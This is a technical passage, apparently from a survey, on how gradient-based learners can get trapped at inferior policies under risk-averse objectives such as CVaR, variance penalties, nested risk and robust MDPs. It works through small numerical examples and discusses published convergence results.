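For a fixed t, the bracket is an average over outcomes, so it is linear in their probabilities. The minimum of these linear functions over t is concave, and the learner minimises it. A concave function has its lowest point at an edge of its domain, and a learner that only goes downhill moves towards an edge that depends on where it starts.

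Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, draw the same distinction between averaging payoffs and averaging distributions for financial positions. Suppose each of two independent investments loses 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. Either one alone has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.1, because the worst tenth of cases consists entirely of losses. An investor who splits her money equally between them loses 1 with probability 0.01 and 0.5 with probability 0.18, which lowers her CVaR to 0.55. If she instead tosses a coin and puts everything into one of them, she still loses 1 with probability 0.1, and her CVaR is still 1. Splitting the money averages the payoffs, whereas tossing a coin averages the distributions and adds another source of risk. A policy that randomises between actions also averages distributions.

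Acciaio and Svindland also prove that, subject to a technical continuity condition, no genuinely risk-averse measure is convex in the distribution. Suppose a measure assigns risk −x to a sure payoff x, and never assigns a gamble less risk than receiving its mean for certain. Every gamble is a mixture of sure payoffs, so if the measure were convex, the gamble's risk would be at most the average risk of those payoffs, which is minus the gamble's mean. By the second assumption, the risk is also at least minus the mean. The measure would therefore equal the negative mean, which is risk-neutral.

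A risk measure can fail to be convex without being concave. Acciaio and Svindland show that CVaR, which they call Average Value at Risk, is concave on distributions, as is the negative mean plus a multiple of the variance. They also construct coherent risk measures that are neither convex nor concave on distributions. Coherent risk measures are defined by four axioms, one of which is that diversification never increases risk.

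Concavity does not always produce a trap, either. The entropic risk measure γ log E[exp(Z/γ)], where γ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion, is the logarithm of an average and therefore concave in the distribution. But because the logarithm is an increasing function, lowering the risk is the same as lowering the average of exp(Z/γ), which is an ordinary expected cost. With two actions, the slope therefore has the same sign at every mixture, and gradient descent finds the better action. CVaR and variance penalties cannot be reduced to an expected cost in this way.

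### Variance penalties

The simplest trap involves no risk in the environment at all. An agent chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a sure payoff of 1, and the designer maximises the mean minus twice the variance. If the agent picks the payoff of 1 with probability p, the mean is p and the variance is p(1−p), so the objective is

p − 2p(1−p) = 2p² − p

The score's slope is 4p − 1, which is negative below p = 1/4. A learner that starts at p = 0.2 therefore moves to p = 0, where it collects nothing and scores 0, although always choosing the better option would score 1. All the variance comes from the learner's own randomising, and near p = 0 the quickest way to remove it is to stop choosing the better option.

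Equal starting probabilities don't help much. They avoid the trap with two options, but if four options pay 0 and one pays 1, the learner starts at p = 0.2, below the threshold of 0.25, and ends at 0. The threshold also depends on the units of the payoffs. If the payoffs are 0 and 10 with the same penalty, the threshold rises to 0.475, because the variance grows with the square of the payoff.

In a process with many steps, the distribution of the total reward is not linear in λ, so the curvature argument needs an addition. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, include the reward collected so far in the state. The distribution of the total reward W is linear in the visits to these enlarged states. E[W] and E[W²] are therefore linear in the visits too, and their achievable pairs form a convex polygon. The variance, E[W²] − (E[W])², is concave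 because the square is subtracted. The same enlargement extends the CVaR argument to processes with many steps, provided the policy can respond to the reward collected so far.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that finding a policy under a limit on the variance is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The proof uses the old puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build a decision process in which half of the runs end at once with a total of zero. In the other half, the agent passes through one state for each number on the list and chooses whether to gain or lose that number. The variance is zero only if every run totals zero, which requires the gains and losses to cancel exactly, and this is possible only if the list can be split. A gradient method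 that always found the policy with the lowest variance in a modest number of steps would therefore solve the puzzle.

This result concerns a limit on the variance, and a penalty can behave differently. In another of their examples, one action has mean 0 and variance 0, a second has mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance must stay below ½. Always taking the second action would break the limit, but an agent that takes it with probability p has variance 2p − p², so it can raise p to about 0.29 and get a positive mean reward. With a penalty k on the variance instead, the objective is p − k(2p − p²). This is convex in p, so randomising never beats the better of the two actions. For k = 0.75, the second action scores 0.25 and the first scores 0, yet a gradient learner that starts below p = 1/3 ends at the first.

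If the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, Mannor and Tsitsiklis's method can compute an approximate trade-off between mean and variance by linear programming on the enlarged states. The method requires the transition probabilities and does not improve a policy through small changes. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the field as lacking an efficient way to optimise the mean and variance of rewards accumulated over a finite horizon.

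Even the global optimum of a variance-penalised objective can be strange. Suppose the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can then take a further 1 or decline it. Always taking it gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Declining it only when the first step paid 1 gives a total of 1 every time, which scores higher for any penalty weight above 2. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn of this behaviour, in which an agent that has done well early on deliberately incurs losses to keep the variance down.

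### A CVaR trap

CVaR does not reward throwing money away this way, since lowering a cost in some runs can never raise the CVaR, but it still creates traps. Suppose that action A costs 1 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, and action B always costs 0.5. At level 0.5, CVaR is the average cost of the worst half of cases. For action A, two fifths of that half cost 1 and the rest cost nothing, so its CVaR is 0.4. Action B's CVaR is 0.5, so action A is better on this measure, and its average cost is also lower (0.2 against 0.5).

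Let θ be the probability of choosing A. The CVaR of the mixture is then

- 0.5 + 0.2θ if θ is at most 0.625, and
- 1 − 0.6θ if θ is higher.

The objective rises from 0.5 at θ = 0 to a peak of 0.625 and then falls to 0.4. A learner that starts with equal probabilities is on the wrong side of the peak, so it moves to θ = 0 and stays with the sure cost of 0.5.

At θ = ½, a tenth of all cases cost 1, half cost 0.5 and the remaining 40 per cent cost nothing. The worst half contains all the cases that cost 1 and most of those that cost 0.5. If the learner chooses A slightly more often, more cases cost 1 and enter the worst half. More cases also cost nothing, but they lie outside the worst half, so they don't affect CVaR. Zero-cost cases start to lower CVaR only when the learner chooses B so rarely that some of them fall into the worst half.

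The formula for CVaR shows how general this is. If a learner has settled on a sure cost c, the slope of the CVaR as it begins to try an alternative with random cost Z is

(1/α) E[max(Z − c, 0)]

for every α below 1. The slope is positive if the alternative has any chance at all of costing more than c, however cheap it usually is. Suppose the alternative to a sure cost of 0.5 costs 0.51 once in a hundred times and is otherwise free. Its CVaR at level 0.5 is about 0.01. A learner with equal starting probabilities nevertheless drifts, very slowly, to the sure cost of 0.5. It would do so from any θ below about 0.505. At level 0.1 the threshold is 0.91, and at level 0.9 it is 0.10. The more cautious the objective, the more starting policies lead to the wrong action here.

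Gradient learners can also get stuck on the riskier action. In the example with actions A and B, if α is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, A has a CVaR of 0.67, so the sure cost of 0.5 is the right choice. But CVaR peaks at θ = 0.875, and a learner that starts above that point ends at A. This complicates the obvious remedy of training on average cost and then switching to the cautious objective. Training on the average leads to A, which is correct at level 0.5. At level 0.3, however, the learner would begin its cautious phase at the riskier action and never leave it.

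In both examples, the choice between actions is itself a source of risk. Measuring the risk of each action separately would remove that source but would also change the objective.

### What the CVaR gradient leaves out

Researchers worked out how to compute the gradients of risk-averse objectives before anyone studied where following those gradients leads. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) derived gradients for the whole class of coherent risk measures, for both static and nested risk. It uses the fact that every coherent measure, including CVaR, can be defined in terms of an adversary who reweights the outcomes within certain limits. For a given policy, finding the worst weights is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The gradient can then be calculated by treating those weights as fixed.

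For CVaR, write q for the cut-off cost at which the worst fraction α begins. The gradient becomes

∇CVaR = (1/α) E[max(Z − q, 0) ∇ log P]

where P is the probability of the run under the current policy. In words, the learner looks only at runs that cost more than q and makes each of them less likely in proportion to its excess. In the example with actions A and B at θ = ½, the cut-off is 0.5. Only the cases that cost 1 exceed it, by 0.5 each, and the formula gives a slope of 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The free cases, which are the reason to choose A, do not appear in the formula. If every run in the worst fraction has the same cost, then none of them exceeds q and the gradient is zero.

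Tamar and colleagues aimed for a locally optimal policy and promised nothing about the global optimum. They saw no reason to hope that either the static or the nested problem would be tractable, except in very limited cases, because the risk can depend on the policy in a complicated and non-convex way. The inferior actions in the examples above are locally optimal, so a learner that settles on them still meets that aim.

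### Nested risk and the size of the loss

Huang and colleagues took up the question of how far such a policy can be from the best one. They study nested risk, where the value of a state obeys a modified Bellman equation:

V(s) = C(s) + γ max over w of Σ P(s′|s) w(s′) V(s′)

Here V(s) is a cost, C(s) is the immediate cost, and P(s′|s) is the probability of moving to s′ under the policy. The adversary chooses the weights w(s′), which for CVaR again average to one and never exceed 1/α. At α = 0.25, the adversary can therefore make a bad next state four times as likely at every step, and two bad states in a row sixteen times as likely. So nested CVaR is at least as pessimistic as static CVaR at the same level, but it is time-consistent, meaning that a plan that is optimal from the start remains optimal at every later stage. Static risk generally lacks this property, which makes it hard to write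 a Bellman equation for it.

Huang and colleagues' motivating example is again a choice between two actions. One has a sure cost of 0.5, and they describe the other as costing 1 with probability 0.8. Because there is only one decision, nested and static risk coincide. At level 0.1, if the learner chooses the second action with a probability of at least 0.125, every case in the worst tenth costs 1. Above that probability the CVaR is 1 and the gradient is zero, so seven-eighths of the possible starting policies never move. They also observe that, for a range of levels below 1, both pure choices are stationary and the starting policy determines which one the learner reaches. This observation fits a probability of 0.2 better than 0.8, and with 0.2 the problem is the choice between A and B above.

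The example satisfies two of the conditions Bhandari and Russo use for expected reward. Coverage is not a problem because there is only one decision, and the learner can represent every mixture of actions, including the best one. But the example violates the requirement that the one-step problem have no suboptimal stationary points. Expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, whereas the CVaR of cost is concave, and minimising a concave function can produce such points.

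Huang and colleagues then bound the loss with a version of gradient domination that has extra terms. The argument is easiest to follow for CVaR and a single decision. Let π be the learner's policy with worst-case weights w and cut-off q, and let π* be the best policy with cut-off q*. Since the weights average to one under π, its CVaR is exactly

q* + E_π[w(Z − q*)]

The same weights may not average to one under π*. But they lie between 0 and 1/α, so w(Z − q*) can never exceed (1/α) max(Z − q*, 0), and the CVaR of π* is at least

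q* + E_π*[w(Z − q*)]

Subtracting and rearranging gives

gap ≤ { E_π[w(Z − q)] − E_π*[w(Z − q)] } + (q − q*)(1 − E_π*[w])

The bracket is the first-order gain from moving towards the best policy, which cannot be positive at a stationary point. That leaves the last term, which is the product of how much the cut-off changes between the policies and how badly weights designed for one policy fit the other. For expected cost, all the weights equal one, so this term is zero and ordinary gradient domination holds.

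At the trap in the example with actions A and B, q is 0.5 and q* is 0. Because the learner tries A very rarely, the adversary gives weight 2 to a cost of 1 and weight 0 to a cost of 0, so the weights average only 0.4 under the best policy. The last term is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The bracket is −0.2, so the two add up to 0.1, which is the gap between 0.5 and 0.4. A learner can't compute the bracket without the best policy, but the bracket is at most zero at a stationary point, and this shows only that the gap is at most 0.3.

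The general result, Lemma 5.3 of the paper, states that

V(π) − V* ≤ D_w · ( max over π′ of ⟨π − π′, ∇V(π)⟩ + ε_L + ε_U )

The sign in the brackets is the opposite of that for rewards because V is a cost. D_w is a coverage ratio computed from the visits under the adversary's reweighted transitions. The policy residual ε_L sums the absolute value of the leftover term over all states, weighted by the learner's reweighted visits. The constraint residual ε_U arises for risk measures whose limits on the adversary depend on the policy, and measures how far those limits are from changing linearly with it. For CVaR the limit is always 1/α, so ε_U is zero.

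The weights can be as large as 1/α, so the bound on ε_L is proportional to 1/α, and the guarantee weakens as the designer asks for more caution. The actual loss may not grow with the bound. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and there is a single decision, no policy can lose more than 1, but at level 0.05 the factor 1 − E_π*[w] can reach 19 in absolute value, and a bound that large is useless to a designer.

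Huang and colleagues construct a case where the two sides of the inequality are equal, which shows that the residuals are not just slack in the proof. One action always costs 1. The other costs 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is never worse and usually better. At level 0.5, the better action has a CVaR of 0.2. A learner that chooses the bad action with probability θ incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.9θ. Once θ reaches 4/9, this probability is at least 0.5, so the CVaR is 1. The loss is then 0.8 (before discounting), and ε_L is also 0.8 at θ = 4/9.

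That policy is at the kink where the flat region begins, so its slope depends on the direction, and a small move towards the better action would help. The example still works if the policy is moved slightly to θ = 0.45, where the gradient is exactly zero, the loss is still 0.8, and the residual is 0.802. A learner that starts with equal probabilities also has a gradient of zero, and would stay there indefinitely even though the loss in its worst half of cases is five times as high as necessary.

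For projected gradient descent with exact slopes, the lemma leads to a convergence bound. After T steps, the gap of the best policy found so far is at most

D √( 32|S|β / ((1−γ)T) ) + ε_L + ε_U

where |S| is the number of states, β bounds how fast the slopes change, D is the largest value of D_w along the way, and the residuals are now upper bounds over all policies. Cutting the first term in half takes four times as many steps. No number of steps reduces the other two.

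The bound assumes that the objective is smooth, but CVaR generally is not. The examples above all have kinks where the learner's worst cases change. Huang and colleagues can guarantee smoothness if the adversary's weights and the cut-offs change at a bounded rate with the policy, but these jump at a kink. The bound also leaves out the factor D that multiplies the residuals in the lemma, and would need it to be consistent with the lemma. Both problems make the upper bound less dependable, but the small examples still show directly that gradient descent can fail.

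### The Cliffwalk experiment

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a problem with many steps by training agents on Cliffwalk, a standard 4-by-12 grid. The agent walks from one bottom corner to the other. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the squares between the two corners are a cliff that gives a reward of −100. The shortest path runs along the cliff's edge. In a second version, the squares next to the cliff are slippery, and the agent sometimes falls from them whichever action it takes.

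Huang and colleagues compared average cost (α = 1) with nested CVaR at level 0.25. Following the CVaR gradient requires averages under the adversary's reweighted transitions, which the agent never experiences. Reweighting whole runs made training diverge, so they instead estimated how much the adversary changes the frequency of visits to each state and corrected for that.

On the slippery grid, the agent trained on average cost took the short path and often failed to reach the goal. The agent trained at level 0.25 learned to walk along the top row, away from the cliff, as a designer would want from a risk-averse agent.

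On the grid without slippery squares, the agent trained at level 0.25 also took a longer path. This detour is a mistake at every level of α, because an agent can walk along the edge without falling as long as it doesn't step off. The mechanism behind the variance trap plausibly explains the mistake. Early in training the policy is still random, so an agent near the edge sometimes steps off, and at level 0.25 the adversary can multiply the probability of such a step by up to four. The agent learns to keep away from the edge because its own random steps make it dangerous. By the time its behaviour is nearly deterministic, it has almost stopped visiting the edge and has little reason to return.

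Huang and colleagues do not test this explanation. The agent may have reached a stationary point, but it may also have been learning too slowly or following poor estimates of the gradient. The policies were softmax tables, whose gradients shrink when an action becomes rare, whereas the theory assumes that the learner adjusts the probabilities directly. The loss is also modest, since even a route along the top row takes 17 steps, against 13 for the shortest path. One could test the explanation by starting the agent on the short path with almost no randomness and seeing whether it stays there. If it did, the outcome would depend on the starting policy, as it does in the choice between A and B.

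Their abstract describes problems with large suboptimality gaps as "abundant and easy to construct". They are certainly easy to construct, since two actions suffice. The evidence that they are abundant is weaker. It consists of two single-decision problems and one grid at one cautious level of α, and none of them shows how often gradient learners get trapped in larger problems.

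## The view that the objective should be changed

Some researchers accept that these traps exist and redefine the cautious objective so that standard learning methods work. One approach stops counting the agent's own random choices as risk. Another still measures risk over the whole run but lets the agent remember what has happened so far. Both make the agent optimise a different quantity, which is sometimes harmless but sometimes reverses which behaviour looks safer.

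### Leaving out the agent's own randomness

Take again the choice between action A, which costs 1 with probability 0.2, and action B, which always costs 0.5. The trap at level 0.5 arises because the designer mixes the outcomes of the two actions before measuring the risk. She can measure first and mix afterwards. A has a CVaR of 0.4 and B has a CVaR of 0.5, so an agent that chooses A with probability θ scores

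0.4θ + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5 − 0.1θ

This falls at the same rate everywhere, so gradient descent reaches A from any starting policy. The variance trap disappears in the same way. A sure payoff has no variance, so an agent that picks the payoff of 1 with probability p now scores p instead of 2p² − p.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call the environment's randomness external risk and the policy's randomness internal risk. They consider only deterministic policies to exclude internal risk, and describe this as standard in their part of the field.

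In a process with many steps, per-action risk changes the Bellman equation for nested risk to

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γ max over w of Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) V(s′) ]

For CVaR, the adversary's weights w(s′) again average to one and never exceed 1/α. Huang and colleagues studied a version in which the adversary reweights the next states after the policy has blended the actions. Here the adversary reweights them separately for each action, and the policy's probabilities stay outside the maximum.

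Multiplying P(s′|s,a) by w(s′) gives new transition probabilities, so the adversary is choosing transitions, with each p(s′) between 0 and P(s′|s,a)/α. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses this correspondence to show that nested coherent risk is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary picks the worst transitions from a given set. He works mainly with deterministic policies and notes that the adversary's set generally depends on the policy when the policy is randomised. The per-action version removes that dependence.

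For nested CVaR, the change does not alter the optimum. The CVaR of a cost is concave in the distribution, so mixing the actions' cost distributions before measuring risk never gives a lower score than measuring each action separately and averaging. The two scores agree for deterministic policies, and the per-action problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Any other policy scores at least as high as this one under the per-action objective, and therefore under the original objective, so the same policy is optimal for both. The argument requires concavity in the distribution, which some coherent risk measures lack.

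In the Cliffwalk grid without slippery squares, every action has only one possible result, so the adversary has nothing to reweight and the per-action objective is just the average cost. With adequate coverage, the needless detour is therefore not a stationary point.

The drawback appears if the agent still randomises when deployed. At θ = ½ the operator faces a CVaR of 0.6, but the per-action score is 0.45. A designer who stops training early, or rewards randomness to keep the agent exploring, would have to recompute the risk with the agent's random choices included.

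### Guarantees for worst-case transitions

Convergence theory for robust decision processes now applies to nested per-action risk. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, minimise expected cost when an adversary chooses the worst transition probabilities from a given set. The set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose independently for each state and action. It is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses independently for each state but without seeing the action. Nested per-action CVaR produces an (s,a)-rectangular set.

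Their algorithm has two loops. The inner loop finds transitions that are close to the worst for the current policy. The outer loop then holds those transitions fixed and takes one ordinary projected gradient step.

There is a short argument that this should reach the optimum. Let p be the worst transitions for a policy π. No policy can have a worst-case cost below the lowest cost attainable under p alone. The suboptimality gap of π is therefore at most its gap in the ordinary decision process with transitions p. The gradient domination inequality bounds the latter gap by the first-order improvement still available.

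The worst-case cost complicates the argument because it has kinks where several sets of transitions tie for worst. A policy π at a kink may be stationary only because the slopes under the tied transitions balance each other. If the adversary chooses separately in each state, one can blend the tied transitions state by state into a single worst case under which π is itself stationary, and the argument still holds. Wang and colleagues instead smooth the objective with a Moreau envelope, which replaces the cost at each policy with the minimum, over all policies, of the cost plus a penalty for distance from the original policy. They then prove a form of gradient domination for the smoothed objective.

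The best policy the method finds comes within ε of the optimum after on the order of 1/ε⁴ outer steps, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) estimates that the method's gradient update needs on the order of S⁴A³/ε⁴ times as much computation as that of ordinary policy gradient, for S states and A actions. With 16 states and 4 actions, S⁴A³ alone is about four million.

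The choice of inner loop also matters. The theorem requires the inner error to shrink by a factor of γ at every outer step. Wang and colleagues offer a gradient method for the inner loop, but their bound on the number of steps it needs grows as one over the square of the permitted error. With γ = 0.9, the bound grows more than a billionfold over the first hundred outer steps. Repeatedly applying the robust Bellman equation avoids this growth, because each pass reduces the error by a factor of γ, so adding one more pass at each outer step is enough.

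They tested the algorithm on randomly generated decision processes of three sizes, with 50 instances of each, and compared its worst-case cost with the optimum computed by robust value iteration. The error fell to zero, which is direct evidence of global convergence. In an inventory problem, where a retailer does not know how demand will change stock levels, the robust method also had a much lower worst-case cost than ordinary policy gradient.

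### When the worst cases are linked

The worst cases in different states are often linked. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that the uncertainty sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular. Wang and colleagues claim that their outer loop still converges to the optimum for non-rectangular sets, provided the inner loop is accurate enough, but a small example shows that this is not true in general.

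A robot stands at a junction and goes right with probability p. In a storeroom, it presses a red button with probability q and a blue one otherwise. The designer thinks that one of two worlds is the real one:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | Earn 0.8 and stop | Enter the storeroom |
| Go right | Enter the storeroom | Earn 1 and stop |
| Press red | Earn 1 | Earn 0 |
| Press blue | Earn 0 | Earn 1 |

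Half of the runs start at the junction and half in the storeroom, so coverage is not a problem. If we ignore discounting, the robot scores ½[0.8(1−p) + pq + q] in World 1 and ½[p + (1−p)(1−q) + (1−q)] in World 2. In either world alone, every stationary point is optimal.

Now suppose the designer maximises the lower of the two scores. At p = 0 and q = 0.4, both scores are 0.6. If the robot raises p by a small amount δ, it must raise q by at least 0.4δ to keep its score in World 1 from falling, but by at most 0.2δ to keep its score in World 2 from falling. Every small move therefore reduces the lower score, so the robot stays at 0.6, although it would score 0.667 in both worlds at p = 1 and q = 2/3.

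*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a class of robust problems. It shows that the objective, again a cost to be minimised, can have strict local minimisers even with randomised policies, and that finding the best policy is NP-hard. The worst case for a given policy can be computed in polynomial time in this class, so the difficulty does not come from an inaccurate inner loop. The paper concludes that gradient methods guaranteed to find the optimum in ordinary decision processes do not converge to it here.

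A designer can restore the guarantee by letting the worst case vary separately in each state, but the robot then prepares for combinations that the designer knows are impossible. In the example, the adversary could use World 1 at the junction and World 2 in the storeroom. The robot's best response is p = 0.375 and q = 0.5, which scores 0.594 in both real worlds, slightly worse than the trap that the change was meant to avoid. If the adversary could also choose separately for each action, the robot would score zero whatever it did.

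The problem gets worse as the number of states grows. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a linked uncertainty set to a ball and the smallest rectangular set around it to a cube. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only about 0.25 per cent of the cube. Most of the remaining volume lies near the corners, where every estimate is badly wrong at once.

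Even evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general linked sets. Kumar and colleagues show that this hardness result does not cover sets defined by a single limit on the total distance from the estimated transitions, and they give an evaluation algorithm for those sets. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* offers a slow, exact evaluation method and a fast, approximate one whose error grows as the set gets further from rectangular. Better evaluation helps the inner loop but does not remove local optima like the one at the junction.

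Nested per-action risk avoids these problems because its definition lets the adversary choose separately for each state and action. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) prove gradient domination and global convergence for a related family in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, assuming exact gradients and a full table of action probabilities. They assess risk slightly differently from Markov coherent risk and show that their risk-sensitive problem is equivalent to a "soft" robust process, in which the adversary incurs a penalty for changing the transitions instead of facing a hard limit.

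### The timing of bad luck

Nested risk has its own drawback, because it depends on when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose two processes each cost 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The first determines the cost in one draw. The second tosses a coin and stops at no cost if it lands heads. Otherwise, it tosses again to determine whether the agent incurs the cost. The total cost has the same distribution in both processes, so the static CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.5 for each.

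The nested CVaR of the first process is also 0.5. In the second process, the adversary can double the probability of a bad second toss from 0.5 to 1, and then do the same to the first toss, so the nested CVaR is 1. An agent that minimises nested risk would accept a certain loss of 0.9 to avoid the second process but not the first.

Grand-Clément's account of static CVaR explains the difference. Static CVaR also corresponds to an adversary that changes transitions, but the product of the adversary's weights over the whole run can't exceed 1/α. At level 0.5, an adversary that doubles the probability of a bad first step has reached the limit and can't raise the probability of any later step that follows it. Nested CVaR applies the limit separately at each step. The shared limit in static CVaR links the adversary's choices across states and times, so static CVaR is one of the hard linked problems.

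The dependence on timing is hard to avoid. Grand-Clément cites a theorem that, under fairly general assumptions, the entropic risk measure is the only one that can be applied step by step and still depend only on the distribution of the total return. If the measure must also be coherent, only the average and the worst case remain, so nested CVaR at any setting between those two depends on more than that distribution.

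### Expected conditional risk measures

Yu and Ying (2023), in *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Policy Gradient Methods*, use a measure that is coherent and time-consistent but does not compound from step to step. They minimise costs that lie between 0 and 1. For the cost of a single step they define

ρ(c) = (1 − k) E[c] + k CVaR(c)

where k sets the weight on bad outcomes. The objective for a whole run is then

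c₁ + γρ(c₂) + Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E[ρ(cₜ)], with the sum starting at t = 3

The agent assesses the risk of each step's cost from the step before, then averages that risk over the ways the run might have reached that point. Yu and Ying call this an expected conditional risk measure.

The formula for the CVaR of a cost contains a minimum over a cut-off, here written η. Because the agent is also minimising, Yu and Ying can make the cut-off part of its action. At each step the agent chooses what to do and also announces a cut-off for the next step's cost. The state carries the cut-off forward, and from the second step on the agent pays a modified cost of

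(k/α) max(cₜ − ηₜ, 0) + (1 − k) cₜ + γk ηₜ₊₁

This leaves an ordinary expected cost in a larger decision process. In the choice between A and B, with k = 1, α = 0.5 and no discounting, choosing A with a cut-off of 0 scores 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, and choosing B with a cut-off of 0.5 scores 0.5. If the cut-off must be 0, 0.5 or 1, every other pair of action and cut-off scores at least 0.5. The agent's score is the average over the pairs it chooses, so it is linear in their probabilities and there is no trap. This amounts to per-action risk, since each action can have its own cut-off and randomising between pairs adds no risk.

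The first step has a different cost formula from the rest, so Yu and Ying cannot simply quote the results for expected reward. They use one policy for the first step and another for all later steps, prove a new performance difference lemma, and derive gradient domination from it. For a full table of action probabilities, the number of steps needed to get within ε is of the order

|S| |A| |H|² / ε²

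apart from factors that depend on coverage, discounting and risk. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |H| is the number of permitted cut-offs. For a softmax table the first two factors are squared and |H|² becomes |H|⁴. The dependence on ε matches the bound that Agarwal and colleagues proved for expected reward.

For small α, the number of steps also grows as 1/α², because the modified cost can be as large as k/α. A more cautious agent may therefore learn more slowly, but the bound has no residual that persists however long the agent trains, unlike the one Huang and colleagues derived. Using a hundred cut-offs also multiplies the bound for the full table by ten thousand, but some problems need only a few. If a step can cost only 1 or 5, for example, the cut-offs 1 and 5 are enough.

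The conditions for this rate are hard to meet. The agent must be able to reach every second-step state, and its first-step policy must keep trying every pair of action and cut-off. The coverage factor in the bound contains one over the smallest probability the policy gives to any pair. Successful learning pushes the probabilities of bad pairs towards zero, so the bound grows without limit. To prevent this, Yu and Ying add a logarithmic barrier, which penalises very small probabilities, to the softmax version. They prove that the smallest probability stays above zero, but not how far above. The bound depends on the square of that probability, so the real rate could be much slower than 1/ε².

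They tested the method on a 4-by-4 Cliffwalk grid with slippery squares. The short path carries a total penalty of 5 if the agent doesn't fall, and a safe path always carries a penalty of 7. At α = 0.05, the agent with k = 0 settled on the short path, the agent with k = 0.25 took a route that combined the two, and the agents with k = 0.5 or more settled on the safe path. They also trained neural networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the agent with k = 1 earned the highest average reward over five runs. The behaviour changed in the expected direction, but neither experiment compared the learned policy with a computed optimum.

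The objective is also a strange one for a designer who cares about whole runs. Suppose one process tosses a coin at the start and then costs either 1 at every step for ever or nothing at all. Another tosses a fresh coin at every step to decide whether that step costs 1. With α = 0.5, k = 1 and a discount factor near 1, the scores per step are roughly as follows:

| Measure | One coin for the whole run | A fresh coin at every step |
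|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Static CVaR | 1 | just over 0.5 |
| Nested CVaR | 1 | 1 |
| Expected conditional risk | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first process, half of all runs are as bad as possible, but after the opening toss each step's cost is predictable from the one before, so Yu and Ying's measure adds almost no penalty for risk. In the second process, every step is a gamble, and the measure penalises each one in full even though the good and bad steps nearly cancel out over a long run. The measure therefore ranks the first process as better, while static CVaR ranks the second as far better. A designer who fears individual accidents might accept this, but one who fears runs that go wrong and stay wrong would have chosen the wrong objective, and she could not learn this from the convergence theorem.

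### Keeping the risk of the whole run

Static CVaR is usually closer to what designers want, but, as the example of the coin-tossing garden robots showed, the visitation distribution does not determine it. An agent with a memory can therefore lower its static CVaR without changing its visitation distribution. Suppose each of two steps costs 0 or 1. One agent tosses a coin to decide the first cost, remembers the result and takes the opposite cost at the second step, so its total is always 1. Another tosses a fresh coin each time, so its total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. At each step, both agents incur a cost of 1 half of the time, so their visitation distributions are identical. Yet the static CVaR at level 0.5 is 1 for the first agent and 1.5 for the second.

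Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to supply that memory. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, restate their method for rewards. For a fixed t, the formula for the CVaR of a return depends on the policy only through the expected shortfall below t, which is an ordinary average. One can therefore treat t as a target and minimise the shortfall step by step, if the state includes the return b that the agent still needs to reach the target. After a reward of r, the amount needed from the next step onwards is

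b′ = (b − r)/γ

Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later rewards. For each target, some time-invariant policy is optimal in the enlarged process, and the designer then picks the best target.

The designer cannot leave the search for the best cut-off t to gradient descent. In the choice between A and B, where outcomes are costs and lower scores are better, action A scores 0.4 + 0.6t and action B scores 1 − t for t up to 0.5. The lower of the two scores is 0.4 at t = 0, rises to 0.625 at t = 0.375, and falls to 0.5 at t = 0.5 before rising again. A learner that adjusts the cut-off and the policy together in small steps can therefore settle on t = 0.5 and action B, which is the original trap. But t is a single number, so the designer can solve the problem for many values of t and compare the results.

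The enlarged state has practical problems too. The running total is continuous and can take a wide range of values. One proposed alternative tracks a risk level between 0 and 1 instead, using a decomposition of CVaR for a fixed policy:

CVaR at level α = min over w of Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) · (CVaR at level αw(s′) from s′ onwards)

This version leaves out the rewards and discounting. The adversary makes some next states more likely, and each next state gets its own risk level. Chow and colleagues based a planning method on this formula in 2015. Others built on it until 2023, when Hau and colleagues found decision processes where it returns the wrong policy.

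Godbout and Durand explain that the method fails because it lets the agent's action depend on the current risk level, which the adversary's weights determine. In a true evaluation of static CVaR, the agent's behaviour is fixed first and the adversary then reweights whole runs. The two calculations agree only if the risk levels satisfy a set of consistency constraints, and for some policies no assignment of levels satisfies them all. The planning method then overestimates the CVaR and may choose a policy because of that inflated estimate. Godbout and Durand also construct a decision process where no single policy of this type is optimal for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution, as methods based on the running total do.

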